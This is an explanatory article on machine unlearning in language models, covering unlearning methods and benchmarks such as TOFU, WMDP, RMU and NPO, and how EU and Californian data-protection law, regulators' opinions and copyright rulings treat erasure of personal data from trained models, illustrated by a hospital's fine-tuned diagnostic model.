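# What It Takes to Erase What an AI Model Has Learned: Data-Protection Law, Certified Unlearning and Behavioural Tests

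## What a model learns and what might be erased from it

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning research that studies how to remove something an AI model learned in training. One reason to do this is that European data-protection law gives people a right to have organisations delete their personal data, some of which has gone into models. Developers also want to remove training examples that turn out to be corrupt. Since about 2023, researchers worried about misuse have wanted models to lose knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon. People with these different aims all speak of making a model "forget", but they mean different things by it.

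### From text to weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Numbers called weights determine those probabilities, and even a fairly small model has several billion weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows in the text, computes a penalty called the next-token prediction loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Repeating this adjustment is called gradient descent. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Fine-tuning continues this training on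 a smaller, specialised body of text.

Each sentence in the training text changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the next sentence changes the same weights again, so no sentence is stored in a place of its own. How far a sentence moves the weights depends on where earlier sentences left them, so an engineer cannot simply calculate its share afterwards and subtract it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that an administrator can find and delete an entry in a training dataset, as in a database, but cannot do the same in the trained model because it has no entries.

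Training data is easier to remove from some simpler models. In 2015 Cao and Yang showed in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* that many learning algorithms depend on their training data only through a small number of sums. Large language models keep no such sums, but a naive Bayes spam filter, for instance, works from counts of how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. To remove one message, the operator subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the filter. Cao and Yang applied the idea to Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, and cut the time needed to remove one bad sample from more than a day of retraining to under a second.

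A model can reproduce its training text word for word, even though no copy of the text sits at any particular place in its weights. It does so when the weights give a high probability to each successive token of a document.

### One patient's letter

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on the letters of 10,000 patients to help its doctors with diagnosis. One patient, who has a rare disease, asks the hospital to erase their data. The hospital can delete the patient's letter from the training files in a minute, but the model has already been trained on it and can do three things that bear on the request. It can reproduce the rest of the letter when given the opening line. It can state the diagnosis when asked about the patient by name, perhaps in words that appear in no letter. It can also identify the disease from a stranger's symptoms.

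Reciting the letter is memorisation, which means reproducing a particular text. Stating the diagnosis, in any wording, conveys information about a person. Recognising the disease in strangers is a capability, which the model can apply to many inputs, including ones written after training ended.

A real case at Yale closely resembles that of the invented hospital. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 real inpatient records. Diagnostic accuracy rose, but the models also reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, the American legal term for health data that can be tied to an individual. When the researchers read 200 outputs by hand, they found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive material, such as family relationships and treatment details, that standard definitions of the term miss. Patients with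 rare diseases are probably at greater risk than most, since models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text, according to research summarised in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*.

Memorisation and disclosure of information about a person need to be measured separately. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a model with nine billion weights on 378,035 notes from 26,948 American family-practice patients and prompted it with what various outsiders might know about a patient. When it was given public facts such as age, marital status and occupation, the model produced hardly any verbatim text and revealed diagnoses only at the rate of chance. When it was given the contents of an ordinary appointment reminder (name, date of birth, date of the last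 visit, doctor, practice), 95.9 per cent of the notes it generated contained training text word for word. That figure overstates the leak, because 36 per cent of the matching tokens were boilerplate, such as section headings and stock phrases about symptoms the patient does not have. Word matching can also miss a leak when a paraphrase or the name of a drug reveals a diagnosis.

Ronaghi and colleagues therefore scored the disclosure of diagnoses separately, both for patients whose notes were in the training data and for matched patients whose notes were not. This comparison was needed to distinguish a fact retained about one patient from a good guess based on age and sex. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the appointment details yielded a score of 0.91 for a past abortion and 0.82 for HIV. These figures are closer to the worst case than to a typical one, because the researchers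 deliberately trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis.

### Three standards of erasure

Data-protection law covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must delete it on request, with exceptions. The law does not cover anonymous information, from which nobody could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. For the hospital, the legal question is whether anyone could still identify the patient from the model. Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still debate how the duty to delete applies to a trained model.

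Certified unlearning compares the hospital's altered model with a model trained on the other 9,999 letters and never on this one. The hospital meets the standard if it alters its model by a procedure with a mathematical proof that the two will be so statistically close that an observer could hardly tell which one they were examining. Two numbers, epsilon and delta, bound the remaining difference. The standard does not limit what either model can do, so if a model trained on the 9,999 letters recognises the disease, the hospital's model may recognise it too.

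Capability removal requires that a model lose an ability, regardless of whose data the ability came from. A model meets this standard if nobody can draw the ability out with direct questions, an elaborately engineered prompt or a little further training. In the hospital's case, the ability would be recognising the disease in any patient. A model that keeps the knowledge but stops showing it in ordinary use does not meet the standard, and this is called suppression. Developers mostly check for capability removal with behavioural tests, which are based only on a model's responses to inputs, and researchers disagree about how much such tests can establish.

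### The vocabulary of removal

Researchers call the training data whose influence must be removed the forget set, $D_f$. The retain set, $D_r = D \setminus D_f$, is the rest of the full training data $D$. The retrained model, $A(D_r)$, is a new model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, using training procedure $A$. When the aim is to remove knowledge rather than particular documents, the forget and retain sets often consist of questions instead. The model should no longer be able to answer the questions in the forget set, but should do as well as before on those in the retain set.

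Exact unlearning produces what retraining without the erased data would have produced. Training starts from random weights and uses the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines unlearning as exact when the procedure gives the same probability distribution over weights as retraining. Agreement between two models on a finite list of prompts does not meet this definition. Retraining from scratch trivially does, but it is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

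Certified unlearning requires a model to be close to a retrained one, within proved bounds, rather than equal to it. Many papers, including *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), call this approximate unlearning. But *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term for methods that only make a model behave like a retrained one on inputs related to the forget set, which is much weaker than a bound on the weights.

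Heuristic unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose or withhold knowledge, without proof that it has done so. Most unlearning of large language models is of this kind. It takes little compute, and the person making the request need not produce the documents the model learned from. This is useful because, as Xu and colleagues observe, a fact or a capability may derive from training records that nobody can list. Someone who wants the model to stop recognising the disease, for example, cannot identify a specific document the way the patient can identify a letter.

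### Two benchmarks and two methods from 2024

Much of the evidence about heuristic unlearning comes from a small set of tools released in 2024. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built a benchmark around 200 fictitious authors, using GPT-4 to invent their biographies and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. A model can have learned about these authors only from the fine-tuning data, so the experimenter knows exactly what to remove. The task simulates a privacy request, in which the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the others. One score measures how useful the model remains. Another, forget quality, compares the probabilities the model assigns to true and false answers about the forgotten authors, and tests statistically whether the pattern matches that of a model that never trained on them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU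 as the field's de facto testbed.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to dangerous knowledge. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25 per cent. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) counts 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, which leaves 408 on chemistry. To avoid publishing instructions for attackers, the experts who wrote the questions tested precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge rather than asking for it directly. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into useful help.

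The same paper introduced RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. As text passes through the layers of a model, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations, which serve as the model's internal representation of the text. RMU fine-tunes the weights of a few layers with a loss in two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

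The forget part pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their trained values. The retain part penalises any shift in the activations for harmless text, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Later layers then receive disrupted activations for text on the hazardous subject.

NPO, or Negative Preference Optimization, works on the answers instead. It grew out of a cruder method, gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse and raises the prediction loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent on its own soon wrecks the model, which ends up producing gibberish. The loss has no ceiling, so the push continues at full strength long after the unwanted answer has become improbable. Their remedy borrows from preference training, in which a developer supplies a better and a worse answer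 to each question. NPO keeps only the worse one, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

averaged over the forget set. Here $r$ is the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted answer $y$ to question $x$, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning began, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating shows what has changed: each step equals the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. That factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely, so the push fades once it has done its work.

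### How the word changed its meaning

Cao and Yang coined "machine unlearning" mainly with privacy in mind. The highest court of the European Union had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. Cao and Yang's other motives were usability and security. A member of their laboratory had lent a laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and the lab member kept receiving news about the show even after deleting the search. Security mattered because attackers slip corrupted samples into the training data of systems such as malware detectors. In all these cases somebody could identify the data to be removed, and the aim was for the system to run afterwards as though that data had never existed.

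Security concerns also led researchers to apply unlearning to dangerous knowledge, but the threat is different. By 2024 developers were training models to refuse harmful requests, and users kept finding prompts that got around the refusals. Developers could filter hazardous documents out of the training data, but anyone able to fine-tune the model could put the information back. Li, Pan and colleagues proposed removing the knowledge from a model before offering it to the public, arguing that a user who got past the model's refusals would then be unable to obtain that knowledge from it.

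The training data in this scheme need not be corrupt, private or even unlawful; much of the biology half of the forget data consists of published research papers. The method has to generalise from this sample to a whole field of knowledge. It succeeds if the model scores low on the questions and as well as before on everything else, and the model is not compared with a retrained one. Bogen and colleagues argue that such methods resemble alignment, which means training models to behave as their developers intend, more than they resemble the removal of data. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) goes further and reports that existing unlearning methods are inconsistent with the original definition of unlearning.

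## How data-protection law defines erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, gives people a right to erasure. It sets out who can demand erasure and when a controller may refuse. The Regulation does not define erasure, so courts and regulators have had to work out what a controller must do to the data. Their early cases concerned exam papers and insurance forms, and European regulators agreed on a common approach to trained models only in December 2024.

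### When a person can demand erasure

The national authorities that enforce the GDPR act together through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a report on how organisations handle erasure requests, lists six grounds for making one:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or processed them;
- the person withdraws the consent on which the processing rests, and the controller has no other legal ground for it;
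- the person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase the data;
- the controller collected the data from a child, on the basis of consent, when offering an online service.

A patient who consented to the hospital's use of their letter for training could withdraw that consent. If the hospital relied on another legal basis, the patient would have to object successfully, or argue that the hospital no longer needs the letter now that training is over.

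A controller can refuse erasure under five exceptions: freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation or public task; public health; legal claims; and archiving, research or statistics. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, each exception applies only where the processing is "necessary" for that purpose. The last exception also requires that erasure would probably make the work impossible or seriously impair it.

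The hospital uses the same letter for two purposes and has to justify each. National law usually obliges hospitals to keep medical records for years, so the letter can stay in the patient's file, but that obligation doesn't justify keeping a second copy in the training data. The research exception looks weak too, because removing one letter in 10,000 would hardly make the model worse. The exception would be stronger if the hospital could comply only by discarding the whole model.

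Article 17 requires the controller to erase data "without undue delay", and the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) uses the same words. Their meaning is unsettled even for ordinary computer systems, mainly because of back-ups. Half of the authorities that contributed to the enforcement report had concerns about back-ups, and one found controllers deleting data in increments over such long periods that it could not easily tell whether they had met the deadline. The EDPB accepts that altering a back-up may be unwise, because an organisation needs an intact copy after an attack. An organisation that leaves its back-ups unaltered must keep a record of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, to any system it restores. A hospital that keeps older saved copies of its model has much the same problem.

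### Destroyed, or only made anonymous?

The EU's highest court came closest to defining erasure in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the exam in 2009 and asked for his script, arguing that it was his personal data. The Irish commissioner thought that exam scripts generally were not personal data, but the court sided with Nowak. It held that information relates to a person when its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and that both the answers and the examiner's comments met this test. It also remarked that a candidate might have the right to have the script, after a certain time, "erased, that is to say, destroyed".

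Those words are weak authority, although they would settle the matter if read literally. Nobody had asked the Court what erasure meant. The judges said only that such a right "cannot be ruled out", and they were interpreting the 1995 Directive that the GDPR replaced. That Directive also let authorities order the "blocking, erasure or destruction of data", which suggests that its drafters saw erasure and destruction as different things. The GDPR also lists the two separately among the kinds of processing in Article 4(2).

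The Austrian data-protection authority took this second view in a decision of 5 December 2018. Someone had asked a company to delete personal details they had entered in an online insurance application, and the company anonymised them instead. According to DORDA's *Austria*, a law firm's note on the case, the authority accepted consistent anonymisation as a valid alternative to physical deletion. Another firm's summary, Fox Rothschild's *Austrian Data Protection Authority Weighs In On Erasure By Anonimization*, explains that the controller may choose the means but must ensure that neither it nor anyone else can restore the link to the person without disproportionate effort. The erasure remains sufficient even if new technology later makes reconstruction possible.

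The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch defends the same conclusion on the grounds that data-protection law lets a controller acquire anonymous data whenever it likes. It would therefore be contradictory to forbid the controller to produce the same data by anonymising what it already has. This argument is sound if the anonymisation has worked, but with a trained model that is usually the point in dispute.

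A decision by one national authority does not bind the others. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026, do not settle the question, because they expressly leave aside the interpretation of provisions that require erasure. They do qualify the Austrian position on future technology. If identification later becomes a realistic prospect, the data become personal again, and the controller is responsible for whatever it does with them from then on. Unlike a controller that destroys the data, one that anonymises them must therefore keep checking whether identification has become a realistic prospect.

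During 2025, 32 authorities investigated how controllers implement the right to erasure, and 764 controllers answered their questions. The EDPB reports that many of them anonymise data instead of deleting it, in some cases to keep statistics. Several authorities found that what these controllers called anonymisation was sometimes only basic pseudonymisation, which replaces the name with a code, or partial masking, which hides part of an entry. Neither meets the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Some large organisations used weak masking, while some mid-sized ones used strong methods. Other controllers thought they had complied when they let users delete an account or an app, while the data stayed in their internal systems.

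The investigation shows that these practices exist but not how common they are. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, but answering was often voluntary, and the report does not count the cases of failed anonymisation. Still, the EDPB's objection to masking is directly relevant to language models. Masking hides an entry from people looking at the screen, but the organisation still holds the data. Suppression likewise leaves a patient's diagnosis in the model.

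### When a trained model contains personal data

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it and it contains nothing for the hospital to erase. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB when a model counts as anonymous, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered three months later in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion is advice that the authorities should take "utmost account" of, and it leaves them to judge each model on its facts.

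Some models cannot be anonymous because they are designed to provide personal data from their training set. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice and any model designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training set. The hospital built its model to help with diagnosis, so the model belongs to the larger and more difficult group that may reveal personal data even though nobody intended it.

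A model has no entries to look up, but the EDPB said that for that group, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, meaning its weights, as mathematical objects. These differ from the original text but may still retain its information. Information can relate to a person even in a form that only software can read, and what matters is whether someone could extract it.

To be anonymous, a model must pass both parts of the test. The first part covers extracting personal data from the model itself, with little or no use of its query interface. The second covers obtaining personal data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. In both cases, the likelihood of obtaining any data subject's personal data from the training set must be "insignificant", taking into account all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use.

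This test is demanding because it applies to "any data subject". A hospital could truthfully report that its model almost never reveals anything about its 10,000 patients and still fail because of one of them, who could well be the patient with the rare disease.

The EDPB also insists that the assessment consider direct access to the model. A measure that changes only the model's outputs may make personal data harder to obtain through queries but do nothing to stop someone who has the weights from extracting it. Authorities may therefore expect more testing and greater resistance to attack from a model that anyone can download than from one that only employees can use. They should also consider what would happen if an internal model leaked.

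The EDPB sets no number for "insignificant", which can mean more than zero. Authorities are to weigh objective factors such as how unusual the training records are, what further information an outsider would need, how much time and money it would take to get it, and what technology is available. The appointment reminders in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues show how little information may be needed, since a relative or co-worker could easily know what they contain. A model that reveals diagnoses in response to such information would be hard to describe as anonymous.

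### What a passed test proves

Hospitals and developers will want to demonstrate that a model is anonymous by attacking it themselves and reporting that the attacks failed. The EDPB names several attacks that such testing could include. In membership inference, the attacker tries to establish whether a person's record was in the training data, while in attribute inference the attacker tries to deduce some characteristic of that person. Regurgitation tests check whether the model repeats its training text. In model inversion and reconstruction attacks, the attacker tries to recover training data from the model.

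According to the Opinion, a model's success in withstanding the best current attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". This reasoning is sound. Extracting one patient's letter is enough to show that a model contains personal data, but a hundred failed attacks don't show that it contains none. A better attack may still succeed, and researchers publish new ones all the time.

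For that reason the EDPB does not let a controller rely on tests alone. Authorities should also look at how the controller chose and filtered the training data, and whether it used privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy. This technique adds calibrated random noise during training to limit the effect of any single record. The controller's files should ideally include a theoretical analysis of the model's resistance to attack, the ratio of training data to parameters, and a record of who tested the model, when and how. None of these items is conclusive by itself.

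The hospital has to make this case, and the patient does not have to prove that their letter is in the weights. If the authority cannot confirm from the evidence that the hospital took effective measures to anonymise the model, it can find that the hospital has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a letter.

### Anonymous to whom

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's highest court held that coded data are not automatically personal for everyone who holds them, because the same information can identify a person to one organisation and not to another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU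 institutions, objected that the SRB had not told those people who would receive their data. The Court held that the duty to inform people about recipients depends on the position of the controller, here the SRB, at the time of collection, and the SRB could identify the people who had commented.

The EDPB's draft Guidelines apply the first of these holdings to anonymisation in general. The assessor must identify each organisation or person who might realistically hold the data, and ask whether that party could single out an individual and so treat that individual differently from others. If the hospital gave its model to an independent research institute, the institute would judge from its own position whether the model was personal data. A cloud company that ran the model on the hospital's instructions would have to judge from the hospital's position, since a controller could otherwise escape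 the law by outsourcing. If the institute could well pass the model on to somebody who might identify the patients, the model would be personal data for the institute too.

This relative approach hardly helps the hospital, which still has the patient's medical file and could recognise the patient from an output that contained no name. The Court's reasoning about the duty to inform suggests that a duty to erase would also depend on what the controller can do, although this is an inference from a case that was not about erasure.

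The EDPB expects controllers to consider friends, neighbours, rogue employees and cybercriminals among the people who might try to identify someone, and warns against assuming that somebody lacks a motive. It does not treat a contractual ban on re-identification as equivalent to a legal one, and it gives even a legal ban less weight if there is evidence that people ignore it. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification, so an assessment made today may not hold for long.

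The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 30 October 2026, after which the EDPB was to consider the responses and adopt a final version. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that most of the text of such drafts typically stays the same after consultation, though the EDPB has changed particular positions before.

The definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed wording, information is not personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, and does not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This last point departs from the draft Guidelines. It would mean that a company that received the hospital's model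 without any means of identifying patients could treat it as anonymous, even if it meant to sell the model to a buyer who could identify them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to the change before it became law, and the EDPB based its July 2026 draft on the existing definition.

### Knowledge about a person and knowledge about people

The draft Guidelines set three criteria for testing whether data are anonymous. No Record Isolation means that the data contain no unique combination of attributes relating to a single individual. No Linkage means, according to the summary by Inside Privacy (2026), that nobody can connect a record to one in another dataset that certainly or very probably relates to the same individual. No Inference means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data. Data that meet all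 three criteria count as anonymous. If data fail any of them, the assessor has to look further before deciding.

The first two criteria suit tables, where each person has a row, rather than a model's weights, which have no rows. A letter extracted from the weights would still be a record like any other. For models, the EDPB points to No Inference, which someone can breach by prompting a model with what they already know about a person and obtaining new information.

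Under the definition, an inference is specific if it relates to one identified or identifiable individual. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data under examination, and be impossible to obtain from general knowledge or data about the wider population. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank's anonymised loan records show that people with certain attributes tend not to repay. The bank applies this pattern to a new applicant and concludes that the applicant is a bad risk. That conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but it does not make the old loan records personal data, because the applicant was never in them and the bank has only applied a generalisation.

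It is hard to tell a generalisation from a retained fact. Ideally, the assessor would trace how the inference was made, but nobody can readily do that through billions of weights. The EDPB's alternative is to compare two versions of the data, one produced with the person's record and one without. For the hospital, this means checking whether an inference about the patient works equally well from $A(D)$, the model trained on all 10,000 letters, and from $A(D_r)$, the model retrained without the patient's letter. If both models suggest the same disease when given the patient's age, town and symptoms, the suggestion depends on general medical knowledge about similar people. If only $A(D)$ suggests it, the information came from the letter.

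If the comparison is impossible because the original data no longer exist, a controller can still argue that anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from general knowledge. It would help the hospital to show that a textbook account of the disease leads to the same diagnosis from the same symptoms.

Certified unlearning also uses the model $A(D_r)$ for comparison, but its requirement is stricter. The EDPB compares the two models only on one conclusion about one person, and they may differ in every other respect.

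The accuracy of an inference also matters, but an inaccurate one can still be personal data. Under the draft Guidelines, someone who infers the salaries of an organisation's entire staff and gets one right, with no way of knowing which, has identified nobody. By that reasoning, a model that attached invented diagnoses to every name would not breach No Inference if it was right about one patient by luck. In its 2024 Opinion, however, the EDPB observed that personal data drawn from a model may be inaccurate because the model has inferred them statistically. A false statement that a named patient has HIV is still information about that patient, and can do them serious harm. The controller may therefore have to deal with the statement even if the model learned nothing from the patient's letter.

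If one person in a dataset is identifiable, the law covers the whole dataset unless the controller handles the personal and anonymous parts separately. Sidley reads the draft as allowing a record-by-record assessment, which works for a table if the controller can remove the personal rows. A model's weights cannot be divided this way, since the same numbers encode what it learned from every letter. If the hospital's model discloses one patient's diagnosis, the hospital has to treat the entire model as containing personal data.

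### California's definition

California specifies what counts as deletion, which the EU left open. Under the regulations that implement its Consumer Privacy Act, a business complies with a deletion request if it permanently and completely erases the personal information from its existing systems, de-identifies it, or aggregates it. De-identification therefore counts as deletion, as anonymisation did for the Austrian authority. For information held in a back-up, a business may delay complying until it restores the back-up to active use, or next accesses it or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose.

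AB 1008, a 2024 law, explicitly extended this to AI. Since January 2025 the Act has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", and its examples include AI systems capable of outputting personal information. This makes it hard for a company to argue that weights are only numbers. The emphasis on output differs from the European test, under which a model can fail because someone with the weights could extract the data, regardless of what the model outputs to ordinary users. The difference may be small in practice, because the Californian list of formats is open-ended and, if somebody can extract a letter from a model, the model can usually be made to output it.

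The Californian right is narrower in other respects. It covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the Act largely exempts medical information that state or federal health-privacy law already governs. A patient of a Californian hospital would therefore probably have no claim under the Act.

### What the patient can have erased

Suppose the patient has withdrawn consent and the hospital has deleted the letter from its training files. In Europe, what else the hospital must do depends on what someone could still extract from the model.

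If the model can recite the letter, it contains the patient's personal data. Removing the name from the output would be the kind of masking that the authorities criticised in 2025. A rare disease, an admission date and a doctor's name can single out one person in a town, and the hospital could match the text to its own files in any case.

The law covers the diagnosis just as fully, whatever words the model uses to convey it. In *Nowak*, the court treated an examiner's opinions about a candidate as personal data, and a statement that a named person has a disease is a much easier case. The hospital would therefore have to show that people who know the patient's name, or the details of an appointment, are very unlikely to extract the diagnosis from the model by any reasonable means. Checking that the model no longer repeats passages of the letter would not show this.

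The patient's right to erasure does not ordinarily cover the model's ability to recognise the disease in other people, even if the patient's letter helped to train it. The EDPB observed in its Opinion that developers often design models trained on personal data to make inferences about other people. Under the draft Guidelines, such inferences do not make the model personal data about the people whose data trained it. When a doctor uses the model on a new patient, the diagnosis is the new patient's personal data, and the hospital has its usual duties towards that person.

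This distinction can be harder to draw when a disease is rare. If only one patient's letter mentions the disease and the model knew nothing of it before fine-tuning, the model recognises it only because of that patient. Anyone who knew that could conclude that a patient with the disease was among the 10,000, and in a small town might guess who it was. The EDPB's comparison would reveal the problem, because a model trained on the other 9,999 letters would not suggest the disease. The hospital would then have to stop the model from exposing the patient, and might be unable to do so without also stopping it from diagnosing the disease in anyone else.

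## What the law asks of a model already trained: blocking outputs, changing the weights or deleting the model

If the hospital's model can disclose the patient's diagnosis, European regulators treat the model itself as containing personal data. They have not agreed on what the hospital must do. The hospital could leave the weights unchanged and block any answer that mentions the patient. It could change the weights, either by retraining without the letter or by using an unlearning method that needs less computation. It could also delete the model. Regulators disagree partly about the law and partly about facts, such as what the weights contain and what a filter can stop.

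### Deleting the letter and blocking the output

The cheapest option is to delete the letter from the training files and put a filter between the model and its users. The filter is a separate program that checks each answer and withholds or rewrites any about the patient, without changing the model's weights.

Hamburg's data-protection authority, the HmbBfDI, offered the boldest defence of this course in July 2024. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), argues mainly that language models store no personal data at all. A typical program cuts the name "Mia Müller" into fragments called tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these identifies anyone, and the model uses the same tokens to build unrelated words. Training adds mathematical relationships between tokens. If the model learns that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", which would make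 "Mühe", the German word for "effort", then on the paper's argument it has learned a pattern in the language that contains no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

The authority then compares weights with data that the EU's highest court has recognised as personal, such as IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers. Each of these is linked to a particular person or to something belonging to one, and the authority finds no such link in tokens or the relationships between them. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can recover a model's training data in the way that a decryption key recovers the whole text of an encrypted file.

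If this is correct, a hospital that only stores a language model on its server isn't processing personal data. Its patients could demand access, correction or erasure for the system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. A company could even use a model that someone else trained unlawfully, although the developer would remain answerable for the training. The authority still advises companies to use filters against extraction. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view in 2023, writing that a model, like a statistical report, is only the result of processing personal data.

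The argument from tokens would wrongly imply that a hospital's paper records contain no personal data, since individual letters of the alphabet carry no information about anyone either. A pair of tokens is also the wrong thing to examine, because a language model predicts each token from all the text before it, often thousands of tokens. Given the opening line of a memorised letter, the probabilities of the following tokens together specify the rest. The point about encryption is true but doesn't help this patient. Although a model loses most of the text it is trained on, the patient's complaint is about text it kept.

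Five months later, the EDPB disagreed with Hamburg and advised that weights can retain personal data in mathematical form. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The BVDW (2025), a German association of digital businesses, still argued to the commissioner that language models are not databases holding personal data in retrievable form. That is true, but the EDPB's test is whether somebody can extract the information.

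Hamburg's data-protection authority conceded that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data under attack, but doubted that this made the data personal in law. The law counts only means of identification that are legal and take no disproportionate effort. An attacker needs expertise, as well as the original training data to tell a real extraction from an invention or a coincidence. In one published attack, the 25 million queries cost only 200 dollars, but the authority objected that this figure excludes the researchers' time and skill and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. It added that bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany.

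This doubt was reasonable for a public chatbot trained on a large part of the internet. It is much weaker for the hospital, whose model is fine-tuned and so of the kind Hamburg itself described as leaking. An attack like the one by Ronaghi and colleagues, using the contents of an appointment reminder, takes no expertise, and the attacker can learn something from the answer without having the original letter.

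### What copyright courts have decided

In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work, and reached opposite results. In Munich, the German music-rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in reply to simple requests. The regional court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the text was stored as probabilities spread across the weights. In its view, it was enough that people could perceive the lyrics with technical help. The judgment was open to appeal.

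In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. English law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy". The High Court held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy because they neither stored nor reproduced Getty's photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The evidence explains part of the difference. The Munich judges saw outputs that matched the lyrics. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy if making it had involved copying, but did not claim that the weights stored its photographs.

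Neither judgment settles the hospital's position, because copyright protects the wording of a text and data-protection law protects the person it is about. A model that states the patient's diagnosis in its own words discloses personal data even if it copies no sentence of the letter, while a copyrighted Christmas song that it recites may contain none. The burden of proof also differs, since GEMA had to prove that particular songs were in the model, whereas the hospital has to prove that its model is anonymous. The Munich ruling does count against Hamburg's broader claim that splitting a text into tokens leaves none of it in the model.

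### The practical case for a filter

A controller can accept that its weights contain personal data and still argue that filtering the model's outputs is enough. Retraining a large model is expensive, while a filter can be deployed the same day. The harm to a patient comes mainly from disclosure, which a good filter prevents. European law already accepts a similar remedy from search engines, which respond to successful requests by removing a page from the results for a person's name while the page stays online.

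The EDPB has adopted part of this reasoning. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) concern private companies that collect training text from the internet with automated tools. They inevitably collect some data on health, religion and other subjects that the GDPR generally forbids them to process. Search engines have the same problem. In *GC and Others* (2019), the EU's highest court held that the prohibition binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means it must check a result after somebody complains.

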